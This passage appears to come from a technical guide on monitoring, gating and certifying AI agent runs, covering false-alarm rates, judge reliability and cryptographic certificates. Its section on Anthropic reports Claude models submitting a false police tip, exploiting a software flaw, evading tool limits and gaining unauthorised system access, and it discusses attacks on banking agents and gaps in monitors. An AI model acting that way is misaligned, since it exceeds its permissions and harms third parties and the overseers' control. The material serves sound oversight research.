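| Office work: any data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office work: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule avoided nearly half of the false alarms and lost about an eighth of the detections. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 25 harmless banking runs. Across all the models combined, 75 of 700 harmless banking runs changed from flagged to clear. This lowered the false-alarm rate by 10.7 percentage points, about half the fall for GPT-4o. No run could change from clear to flagged, because the payee rule only removes alarms that the general rule would have raised.

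The gain shrinks further when all the rules run together, because a harmless run that no longer triggers the transfer rule may still trigger the one about settings. With both refined rules in place, the full set flagged 24.2% of harmless runs across AgentDojo, down from 29.0%, while detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%. The drop of nearly five points would save reviewers useful time, but as a gate the full set would still interrupt far too many ordinary tasks.

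#### When the warning came

The recordings also show at which call a rule first fired.

| First alarm | Successful AgentDojo attacks | STAC chains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At the final harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

In AgentDojo, about half the attacks triggered an alarm before the harmful call, typically one call earlier. In STAC, the alarm mostly came at the final call, because the harm in each chain comes at the end. A gate could still have acted on that alarm if it checked the call before running it.

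The 52.4% probably overstates how many attacks the rules detected early. The same rules fire on 29.3% of harmless runs, so some of the early alarms must have come from the user's ordinary task rather than the attack. An employee who looked into such an alarm might have found a legitimate payment and let the run continue.

### What a recording can't show

The shop has already paid refund C by the time an auditor finds it. Offline checking can lead to a refund claim, an apology or a better gate for the next run, but it can't prevent harm in the run it examines.

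A recording also cannot show what the agent would have done if a gate had stopped it. Deleting refund C from the recording and recalculating the total as 370 euros does not prove that a gate would have produced a compliant run. The agent might instead have asked for 130 euros, which R3 permits, or promised the customer a payment that the shop would not make. It might also have sent the missing notices after being reminded of the rules.

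The uncertainty is large in practice. Zheng and colleagues found that blocked coding agents were far more likely to comply if the block came with a reason. A recording made without the gate could not have shown this, so Kekatos and colleagues describe their benign firing rate as the share of harmless runs that a gate might interrupt. Some interrupted agents would have found another way to finish the task, and others would have given up.

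Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith treat auditing, monitoring and intervention together. All three can use the same formula, but only intervention changes the agent's behaviour, so a developer has to run the agent again with the intervention switched on to find out whether it works. Replaying recorded runs first can narrow down the choice of rules. For example, there is little reason to run a live test of a rule that would have fired on 79% of harmless banking runs.

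### How Anthropic found its agents' actions

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The tip never reached the homicide investigators because it had gone to the police department's spam folder.

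Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes this case and others. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

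Anthropic found them in old recordings, during a review of the models' activity that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Сизов takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its software was doing in real time.

An earlier search shows how easily such a review can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. To save time, it relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set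 in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, although four is a small sample. The result also doesn't cover less serious conduct. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip.

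Anthropic also uses online checks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because an agent whose task is to visit random web pages is supposed to have internet access.

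The written instructions would not have been enough either. They prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted by ABC News. A monitor that enforced this list exactly could have checked the whole trace and reported no violation. An offline review finds such a case only if it also looks for harmful conduct that no rule mentions. Once someone finds the gap and adds a rule, a gate can stop the next form before the agent submits it.

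## Testing whether the checker's verdicts are right

A new rule can be wrong. For example, a gate on web forms might block harmless forms or let another false tip through. Testers measure how often a checker errs by comparing its verdicts with labels, which are verdicts reached another way, often by people who have read the whole run.

### Labelling the test runs

Each test run needs separate labels for at least three questions: whether the agent completed the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to act at all. An agent that pays an owed refund without verifying the customer completes the task but breaks R2. If it turns away a customer who was owed a refund, it breaks none of R1 to R4, but it fails the task and makes the wrong decision. A single label of "good" or "bad" would hide which of these errors a checker can find. The policy label also needs one entry per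 obligation, so that a monitor for R3 isn't penalized for missing a breach of R2.

Testers can also create runs whose faults they already know. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated refund desk. A scripted agent handled each request correctly. A program then changed one step, for example by skipping the eligibility check, and replayed the run. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 with one fault each.

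In four of the six fault types, the request and the agent's final reply were the same as in the matching correct run, so a model that read only those two texts couldn't detect the faults. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. A tester should therefore subtract the share of matching correct runs that a checker flags from the share of faulty runs it flags, which gives zero here. A smaller model caught 99% of all the faults, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

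The larger model did far better when it read every step and was told to check each one. It caught every fault in those four types and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. But when the fault was an invented promise in the final reply, it caught only 9 of 50, and 8 of those 9 promises used the same sentence. It also did worse on an agent's own mistakes. Of 60 runs by a real agent, 13 had faults that a rule-based check could identify, and the model flagged 6 of them. A test set therefore needs natural failures as well as planted ones.

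Errors should be counted both per action and per run, because they cluster and one rate can't be calculated from the other. The per-action false-alarm rate shows how often a gate will interrupt the agent needlessly, and the per-run rate shows how many runs a reviewer will have to open needlessly. For R4, errors should also be counted per duty, because a missing notice is not an action. On the original refund run, a monitor that reports only one of the two missing notices gives the right verdict on the run but finds only half the breaches.

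### Wrongly certified and wrongly refused runs

Liu Yanglet and colleagues define a certifier's errors as shares of all the runs an agent proposes. Take an invented set of 1,000 proposed runs, of which 100 would break the policy:

| | Certified | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the policy | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Forbidden by the policy | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

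The share of forbidden proposals, g, is 10%. The wrongly certified share, u, is 1%, and the wrongly refused share, m, is 4.5%. The share certified, y, follows from the other three:

y = 1 − g − m + u = 1 − 0.10 − 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.865.

A rise in y can be an improvement or a problem, because the certifier may be refusing fewer permitted runs or certifying more forbidden ones. The sum u + m, here 5.5%, measures how far the certifier's decisions are from the policy. But it counts both errors equally, and a shop would usually rather delay a valid refund than pay a forbidden one.

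The 1% is also low partly because the agent proposed few forbidden runs. The certifier approved one in ten of them, and about 1.2% of its certificates are wrong. If the shop switched to an agent that proposed 500 forbidden runs in 1,000, and the certifier stayed as accurate on each kind of run, it would issue 525 certificates, and 50 of them (9.5%) would be wrong. So the shop has to measure these shares again whenever it changes the agent.

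### Four ways to score 2,160 runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four checkers on 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each of 90 tasks three times under four gate settings. The checkers were:

- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key;
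- a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversation and tool calls;
- the same judge with the policy document;
- a simple trace check without a model, which compared whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether one occurred.

Having a judge score the same run twice doesn't test whether its verdicts are accurate. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. In most of the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the benchmark had failed, which happened in 929 of the 1,007 runs the benchmark failed.

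Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any checker's verdict. They agreed on task success in 84% of runs, on the decision to act in 75%, and on policy compliance in 65%. After they settled on a common standard for compliance and labelled it again, agreement rose to 74%, and they resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. Their standard counts a run as compliant if its final state complies, even if the agent had to correct a mistake on the way. That standard wouldn't suit R2, because an identity check after the refund comes too late.

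In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a forbidden write, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. The table gives the results when the judges read full transcripts. In the main test, which shortened long transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 forbidden writes, with or without the policy.

| Checker | Forbidden writes passed, out of 11 | Wrong decisions to act caught, out of 53 | Fully correct runs failed, out of 55 |
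|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Trace check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The policy document barely affected the two weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol much stricter. With the document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs, so a gate that strict would stop most of the agent's legitimate work.

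The information given to the trace check guaranteed its perfect score on forbidden writes. Im used the answer key both to tell the check whether each task called for a write and to define which writes were forbidden, so the check had to flag all 11.

A deployed service doesn't have that answer key. Writing one for the refund agent would mean deciding in advance whether the customer is owed a refund, which is the agent's job. Im suggests specifying for each type of request whether a write should follow. This would work for a question about opening hours, which should never lead to a refund, but not for a complaint that may or may not justify one. Even with the key, the check missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those, the task called for a write, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

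On policy compliance, none of the four checkers beat a rule that labels every run "compliant". With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, that rule matched 68.8% of the labels, and the checkers matched 59.5% to 67.2%. Testers should always compare checkers against a trivial rule like this, because a checker can match most labels simply because most runs comply.

#### Why the gates made no clear difference

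Im's gate settings built on one another. The first had no gate. In the second, a model checked each proposed write but only recorded its objections. The third also gave the agent up to two chances to revise, then let the last version through. Only the fourth could block a write.

Without gates, 60 of 540 runs (11.1%) contained a forbidden write, and 58 of those were airline runs. The fourth setting did not reduce this rate by a statistically significant amount. Its most promising result was for the GPT-4.1 mini agent on airline tasks, where only the run without gates had a forbidden write in 11 matched pairs and only the run with gates had one in 4, a difference that could be chance. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the trace check showed 17 runs changing from success to failure with gates and 4 changing from failure to success. That difference wasn't significant either, after correction for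 the number of comparisons.

The problem was partly that the checking model couldn't read the whole run. It received the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only the last 8 if the text was still too long. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so it was cut off. The model repeatedly rejected a valid change because it couldn't confirm the status, and the gate ended the run. In another run, the text the model received no longer included the customer's authentication, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

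Im traced these failures in individual runs and didn't measure how many others had the same cause. Missing text explains why the gates rejected valid requests, but not why they let forbidden writes through, which may be due to the choice of model. The gates used GPT-4.1 mini with the policy, and the same combination passed all 11 forbidden writes when used as a judge. The result is therefore weak evidence about gates with a complete record or a stronger model, but it shows that a tester has to give the checker exactly the input it will receive in use.

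### Other tests of model judges

Judges do better on narrow questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) had a model judge phone-using agents against lists of specific criteria. Across 100 runs, it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges on 200 human-labelled cases from coding agents. They agreed strongly with people on which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions, as many whole-run obligations do.

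Some judges report too many violations. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to check four rules for a flight-booking agent, such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other on 208 cases, but the judge matched them on only 39.6%. Whenever it reported a missing confirmation in that sample, it was wrong.

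The judge's errors also distorted training. Mishra and colleagues were training a second model to provoke violations and rewarded it partly on the judge's verdicts. The judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302 in one version, but none held up when checked with a fixed rule. An agent trained against one checker therefore needs a different one to measure its progress.

Newer judges still make large errors when they see only the result. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested judges on code changes from 35 coding agents and compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the changes that failed those tests, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66%. The judges read only the problem and the proposed change, so these rates don't apply to judges that can read the whole run.

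The judges also accepted failed changes from stronger agents more often, even on the same problems. Li tried to correct for a judge's errors using error rates measured on the previous version of an agent, but this raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. After a model upgrade, the shop should label new runs instead of reusing the old error rates.

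In a separate test, Li gave judges the policy and the whole conversation from τ-bench runs. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignores. For a policy check, penalising that habit may be more appropriate than ignoring it.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *GAUGE* (2026) used judges to decide which of two similar agents was better. Averaging four judges' scores gave the wrong answer on 27 of 87 pairs, as many as the best single judge, because the judges failed on the same pairs. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close roughly halved the error on the rest. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra identified the same step as the point of failure in 52 of 57 runs, but each agreed with GPT-5.5 in only 15 or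 16. Agreement between closely related models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

A team can require a judge to pass a test before relying on it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a kappa of at least 0.70 against human labels on each of two sets of 30 dialogues, and people could reject no more than 15% of the judge's reports of lying on each set. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed perfectly with the human labels on one set but reached only 0.64 on the other, so testing on a single set could have been misleading. A single overall score can also hide weaknesses. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports judges' reliability separately by what they measure, how hard the task is, and whether they have a reference answer.

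### When 3% of the alarms are right

Because attacks are rare in real use, false alarms also limit the payee rule, which flagged 70% of successful banking attacks and 24% of harmless banking runs in the test by Kekatos and colleagues. Suppose that 1% of a bank's runs are bad and that these rates hold. In 10,000 runs, the rule would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
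| Harmless runs | 2,376 | 7,524 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,446 | 7,554 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,446 alarms, 70 are right, or about 3%. Harmless runs outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. The 24% false-alarm rate comes from only 25 harmless runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11.5% to 43.4%. The share of alarms that are right would then range from about 6% down to 2%.

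If the bank used the rule as a gate, it would block 34 harmless runs for every bad one it stopped, and 30 bad runs would still get through. For half of its blocks to be right, the share of harmless runs it flags would have to fall to 0.7% while it still caught the same share of bad runs. Until then, the bank could respond to an alarm with something less disruptive than a block, such as asking the customer to confirm a new payee.

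The rule helps human reviewers even though only 3% of the runs it flags are bad. A reviewer would find one bad run in every 35 flagged runs, compared with one in every 100 runs chosen at random. Reading all the flagged runs at five minutes each would take about 204 hours, or roughly three hours for each bad run found. This may be worthwhile for large transfers but not for small refunds. The reviewer should also read a random sample of unflagged runs, because otherwise nobody will discover the 30 bad runs that the rule missed.

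The rule does little to support a claim of compliance, because a run without an alarm has a 99.6% chance of being harmless, up from 99% before the check. The number of alarms is also a poor estimate of the number of violations, since the rule flags 24% of runs when only 1% are bad.

### What zero violations in 300 runs can prove

Suppose the shop checks 300 randomly chosen refund runs and finds no violations. If each run independently had a 1% chance of containing one, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be just under 1%. When a check finds no violations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

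If these runs were a test of a gate, the shop could not conclude that the gate stops everything. At 100,000 runs a year, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 violations. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Showing that a gate fires on fewer than 0.7% of harmless runs takes more than 400 such runs, even if it fires on none of them.

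If the shop can tolerate a violation in up to 1% of runs, the result could justify having people review a sample of runs instead of all of them. It wouldn't justify ending review, since the rate may change with the agent, the policy or the customers.

A claim of compliance should give the number of runs checked and an upper limit on the violation rate, such as "We found no violations in 300 randomly chosen runs, so the rate is probably below 1%." Saying only that the agent complies with the policy would go beyond the evidence.

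The 1% limit assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 30 repetitions of each of ten tasks, and the task alone determined whether the agent broke the policy, the shop would have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit would be 26%. To account for this problem, Im treated all 24 runs of a task as one group in the statistics.

The limit also holds only if the checker catches every violation. If it catches only 70% of them and finds none in 300 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.4%.

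## Issuing a certificate and stating what it covers

An auditor or a customer usually asks about a single run, while a violation rate describes many. The shop can issue a certificate for that run, with evidence the auditor can check. The certificate can cover either the proposed trace (the agent's plan) or the realised trace (what the agent did).

The choice matters most for R4, which a gate can't enforce from the run's history alone. A certifier can check that a plan includes a notice for every refund, and reject the plan if it doesn't. The plan "verify the customer, refund 180 euros, send the notice" would pass this check, but the agent could still pay the refund and stop before sending the notice. A certificate for the realised trace can establish that the notice went out, but only after the shop has paid.

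### Proposal, certification and execution

Liu Yanglet and colleagues divide the work among three roles. A generator, such as the agent, proposes a trace. A certifier checks the trace against the policy, then issues a certificate, rejects the trace or refers it to a person or a stronger certifier. An executor carries out only certified traces. The agent may supply evidence, but it can't approve its own plan.

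The architecture rests on four axioms:

1. Policy boundary: the policy determines which traces are permitted.
2. Sound certification: every certified trace is permitted.
3. Execution authorisation: the executor accepts only certified traces.
4. Execution conformance: the realised trace matches the certified plan, or the executor halts, rolls back or refers the case to someone before an irreversible action. A realised trace that matches a permitted plan must itself be permitted.

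The first theorem is that every plan the executor accepts is permitted. If the executor accepts a plan, the plan has a certificate (axiom 3), and every plan with a certificate is permitted (axiom 2). The second theorem extends this to the realised trace, which is permitted by axiom 4 because it matches a permitted plan.

The certifier doesn't have to recognise every permitted plan. One that rejected everything would satisfy the axioms, although the agent could then do nothing.

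### What the theorems assume

The proofs are short because most of the difficulty is in the axioms. Axiom 2 allows no wrong certificates, but real checkers issue some. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a system in which a company makes promises about its agent and deposits money to back them. If a user reports a broken promise, a program checks the recorded run, and a confirmed violation triggers a payment.

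Across three benchmarks, the program detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Issuing a certificate of compliance whenever it found no violation would have certified the other 36.4%. Many of the misses involved information that the agents had recorded only as free text, such as a user's permission. Recording this information in structured form raised detection to 79.8% and the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 7.4%. The program always gives the same verdict on the same record, but that verdict can still be wrong.

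Axiom 4 assumes that somebody can fix a plan in advance, but an agent chooses its steps based on what its tools return. When a customer writes in, the refund agent doesn't yet have the order or the prices. It could submit a conditional plan, such as "for each of the three products, refund the price paid, up to 200 euros". The certifier would then have to consider the worst case, 600 euros, and reject the plan under R3 even if the actual prices came to 450.

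As an alternative for long workflows, Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose certifying again before each irreversible step, which lets the certifier use the real prices. The certifier then does much the same job as a gate with a complete record. To keep the advantage for R4, the agent would also have to resubmit the rest of its plan each time, including the notices still to come.

Halting can also leave a policy violated. Suppose the certified plan is to issue a refund and then send a notice, but the mail server fails after the refund goes out. The executor can halt, but R4 still requires the notice. The second theorem doesn't cover this run, because its proof applies only if execution proceeds.

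### Past evidence, risk tiers and objections

Liu Yanglet and colleagues call the certifier's store of past evidence "proof memory" and measure its capacity as the logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A certifier can certify only the properties that its memory can distinguish. For R3, with refunds in whole euros, there are 501 permitted totals from 0 to 500, so about 9 bits are enough. Certifying a figure in a financial report takes much more memory, because the certifier needs the source, the reporting period, the units and the calculation.

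Proof memory also holds the history of the policy, so an auditor can look up which version applied to a run. If the shop adds an obligation and no exceptions, runs certified under the old version may fail the new one, but any run that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one.

Because full certification of every action would be expensive, the paper proposes six tiers:

| Tier | Kind of action | Evidence required |
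|---|---|---|
| C0 | No outside effect | A log entry |
| C1 | Low-risk answer | A light record of sources |
| C2 | Research claim or statement to a client | Evidence and sources |
| C3 | Access to sensitive data or tools | Access rights, purpose and privacy |
| C4 | Regulated or irreversible action | Authorisation, policy, risk and audit evidence |
| C5 | Action with systemic effects or high liability | Review by a person, an outside body or a regulator |

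A refund belongs in C4, and looking up a customer's order probably belongs in C3. The shop should also assign a tier to the run as a whole, since hundreds of permitted lookups could together expose the customer list.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues reject the objection that stronger models will make certificates unnecessary, because a model can choose the right refund without having the authority to pay it. The objection is partly right, since a better agent proposes fewer forbidden runs and so gives a fallible certifier fewer chances to approve one, but the auditor still needs evidence about the run in question.

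A harmless final message can follow an unauthorised search, which answers the objection that checking the agent's output is enough. The paper offers the tiers and reuse of earlier evidence as its answer to the objection that certification costs too much. This answer is untested, since the paper reports no implementation or cost measurements.

### Four forms of evidence

The architecture leaves open what a certificate contains. Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence, which support different claims.

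| Form | What a valid certificate proves | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log with replay | The recorded actions had signed permission, and nobody has altered the record | The gate's decisions and the completeness of the log |
| Machine-checked proof | Each action met its written conditions | The conditions and the description of the system's state |
| Cryptographic certificate of validity | Some data satisfy the encoded policy | The translation of the policy, and the link between the data and the run |
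| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without revealing the private data | The same translation and link, which the reader can't inspect in the data |

#### Signed logs with replay

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) issue a certificate for the trace of an actual run if it passes five checks. The run must start under a valid contract, which sets out what the agent may do and for how long. Every action with an effect needs a signed permission from the gate, and a refused action must have no effect. The log's signatures and hash chain must be intact, and the recorded inputs must match those listed for replay. An auditor can then replay the run with the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again.

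They prove a limit on the chance that a trace passes the checks although one of the intended guarantees has failed:

P(false acceptance) ≤ ε_crypto + ε_trace + ε_inputs + ε_clock.

The first term is the chance of a forged signature or a hash collision, which is negligible with sound cryptography. The others are the chances that an action is missing from the log, that the run used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. These depend on how the company operates its systems, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the gate or the recorder.

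A company can reduce the risk that actions are missing from the log by giving only one component the credentials to make changes and requiring it to log each change before making it. In the shop, only that component would hold the key to the payment service.

In a prototype on one machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. This lengthened a minimal 4.1-millisecond task by 65.9%, but a batch of 50 parallel tasks by 4.4%. The checks rejected every altered trace and every attempt to bypass the gate in 10,000 trials of each type of attack. Rhodes and Kang note that this result follows from the design and doesn't measure security against an attacker who can forge signatures.

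The five checks don't re-evaluate the gate's decisions. If a gate without memory had signed all three payments in the original refund run, the run could get a valid certificate despite paying 540 euros.

#### Machine-checked proofs of action safety

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) uses Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, to state what must hold before each action (its precondition) and after it (its postcondition). In a constructed example, an agent has to delete a user's drafts that are more than 30 days old. The precondition for each deletion is that the file exists, is old enough, belongs to the user and is in a permitted folder.

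A 52-day-old file that belongs to the user passes the check. The file `team_design.md` fails because it belongs to the team, so the software blocks its deletion. The agent completes seven of the nine deletions, and the certificate lists the two that the software blocked.

In an experiment, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe file operations into agents' runs. The Lean conditions blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Neither blocked any of 6 harmless operations. Of the six unsafe operations that the Lean conditions missed, five were deletions within a limit of five. The sixth moved a recently changed file, which was allowed because the rule for moves had no condition on the file's age. Every operation that broke a written condition was blocked, so the misses came from the conditions rather than the proofs.

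The paper describes the action proof as "axiom-free", meaning it relies on no unproved mathematical assumption. Koomullil points out that this doesn't show that the conditions express what the user wants.

#### Cryptographic certificates of validity

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a short proof of compliance to an action before it takes effect. The policy first becomes an expression that equals zero if the policy holds and is positive otherwise. A claim that two numbers are equal becomes the square of their difference. "And" becomes addition, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if each is zero, and "or" becomes multiplication. A limit contributes zero if the value is within it and one otherwise.

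Suppose the agent states a total T for three refunds a₁, a₂ and a₃. R3 then requires that T is their sum and is at most 500:

(T − a₁ − a₂ − a₃)² + [T > 500] = 0,

where the bracket is 1 if T exceeds 500 and 0 otherwise. For the original run, an honest total of 540 gives 0 + 1 = 1. If the agent falsely states 500, the result is 40² + 0 = 1,600. Both fail.

A cryptographic proof system can then produce a short proof that the prover has data for which the expression is zero. The receiver checks the proof without repeating the calculation or trusting the agent. Gabbay's certificate also identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings for checking the proof. The certificate doesn't show that the policy was good or that the program translating it has no bugs. The paper gives no measurements of how long such proofs take, and the practical version of the translation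 is still in development.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

The evidence for a certificate may contain customers' private data. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a limit of $10 million without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. The agent first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the amount but hides it. It then proves that neither the amount nor the limit minus the amount is negative. For R3 and a total of 370 euros, these two hidden numbers would be 370 and 130.

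On one virtual processor, a proof for numbers of up to 32 bits took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check. The proof was 608 bytes long. Each proof is tied to one request, one order and one version of the rule, so an agent can't reuse it for another order.

The proof concerns the committed number, which may be false. An agent that had paid 540 euros could commit to 370 and produce a valid proof that 370 is within the limit. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and proposes running the prover in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that can attest which program it is running. The program also needs a secure connection to the original records. So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this design only with a simulated attestation authority.

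Rules that need judgement, such as whether a message suits the client, don't reduce to such arithmetic. An observer can still see which rule an agent proved it followed and when, and that information may be sensitive.

Proving that a language model computed its answer correctly is much slower. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) instead proves that a rerun of the model closely matches the recorded output, and generating that proof takes less than a second. Only a designated auditor can check the proof, so the shop couldn't use it to convince a customer.

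### How a valid certificate can mislead

Liu Yanglet and colleagues list ways in which certificates fail, and several can affect the refund agent even if every signature is valid.

An approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. For example, an employee may approve a refund for a lost parcel on Monday, and the parcel may arrive on Tuesday before the agent pays. Hua and colleagues' verifier accepts an approval only if it came before the action and covers the same session, action, tool and inputs. That prevents the agent from changing the amount, but not from using an approval after the facts have changed, so the approval also needs an expiry time. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) adds a field for whether the approval step could have stopped the action, since some software imports the approval record only after the action has happened.

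The policy version can also be out of date. If the shop lowers R1's limit to 150 euros after certifying a plan to refund 180, the executor has to detect the change before it pays. Gopalakrishna's system rejects a proof made for another version. Rhodes and Kang use a revocation list to withdraw issued certificates from future use without altering the record that the runs were valid at the time.

Koomullil proposes a summary card for certificates that gives one of four verdicts, including "certified". The card's built-in consistency check doesn't examine the expiry date or the field that records whether the run stayed within its budget. Koomullil deliberately leaves these to the recipient, so a recipient who reads only the verdict could accept an expired card.

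A tool may behave differently from the plan. Suppose the plan is to refund 180 euros, but the `refund` tool adds 25 euros for postage. The call matches the plan, but the payment of 205 euros breaks R1. The conformance check therefore has to compare both the call and the tool's effect with the plan.

Somebody may also use a weak certifier for a high-risk action, which Liu Yanglet and colleagues call certificate laundering. If a certificate comes from a program that checks only refund amounts, the executor shouldn't accept it as permission for the whole run. The executor needs a list of which certifiers may approve which actions. Anyone reading the certificate also needs to see how much evidence the certifier had. In Wang's test on 96 traces, every trace counted as ready for replay, although only about half of the expected records from the agents' software were present.

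The hardest failure to detect is a valid proof that a run meets a badly written obligation. The faulty version of R4 lets one notice cover any number of refunds, so the original refund run satisfies it, and a Lean, cryptographic or zero-knowledge proof of that would pass. Stronger cryptography can't correct the formula, so the issuer has to test it before relying on it, and should attach it to the certificate for readers to compare with the policy sentence.

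### A specimen certificate

Suppose a gate refuses refund C at step 5 of the refund run, the agent sends the notice for refund B at step 6, and the run ends at step 7. After checking the finished recording, the shop could issue this certificate:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Realised trace, from the customer's request to the end of the run |
| Trace | Run 4127, with the hash of the complete record |
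| Policy | Refund policy, version 3, in force throughout the run |
| R1: satisfied | Refunds A and B were 180 and 190 euros, each at most 200. |
| R2: satisfied | The identity check succeeded at step 1, for the customer who received both refunds. |
| R3: satisfied | The refunds total 370 euros, at most 500. The gate refused refund C, and the payment provider lists no such payment. |
| R4: satisfied | The agent sent notice A at step 3 and notice B at step 6. The mail server accepted both before step 7. |
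| Checker | Monitor version 8, with formulas and tool list attached; no errors on 300 labelled test runs |
| Completeness | The log agrees with the payment provider's list and the mail server's log, in both directions. |
| Undecided | Whether refund B will clear, since the provider lists it as pending; R1 to R4 hold either way |
| Excluded | R5; whether the shop owed the refunds; whether the notices explain them; whether the customer's identity documents were genuine |
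| Issuer | The shop's audit department, authorised to certify R1 to R4 for refund runs; signature, date and address of the revocation list |

The auditor can recompute the hash, rerun the monitors and compare the payments with the provider's list. The signature establishes only who issued the certificate. *Certificate of Action*, a proposal for AI agents in legal work, builds on the signature and timestamp systems that support legally recognised electronic signatures, so the shop wouldn't need to invent its own.

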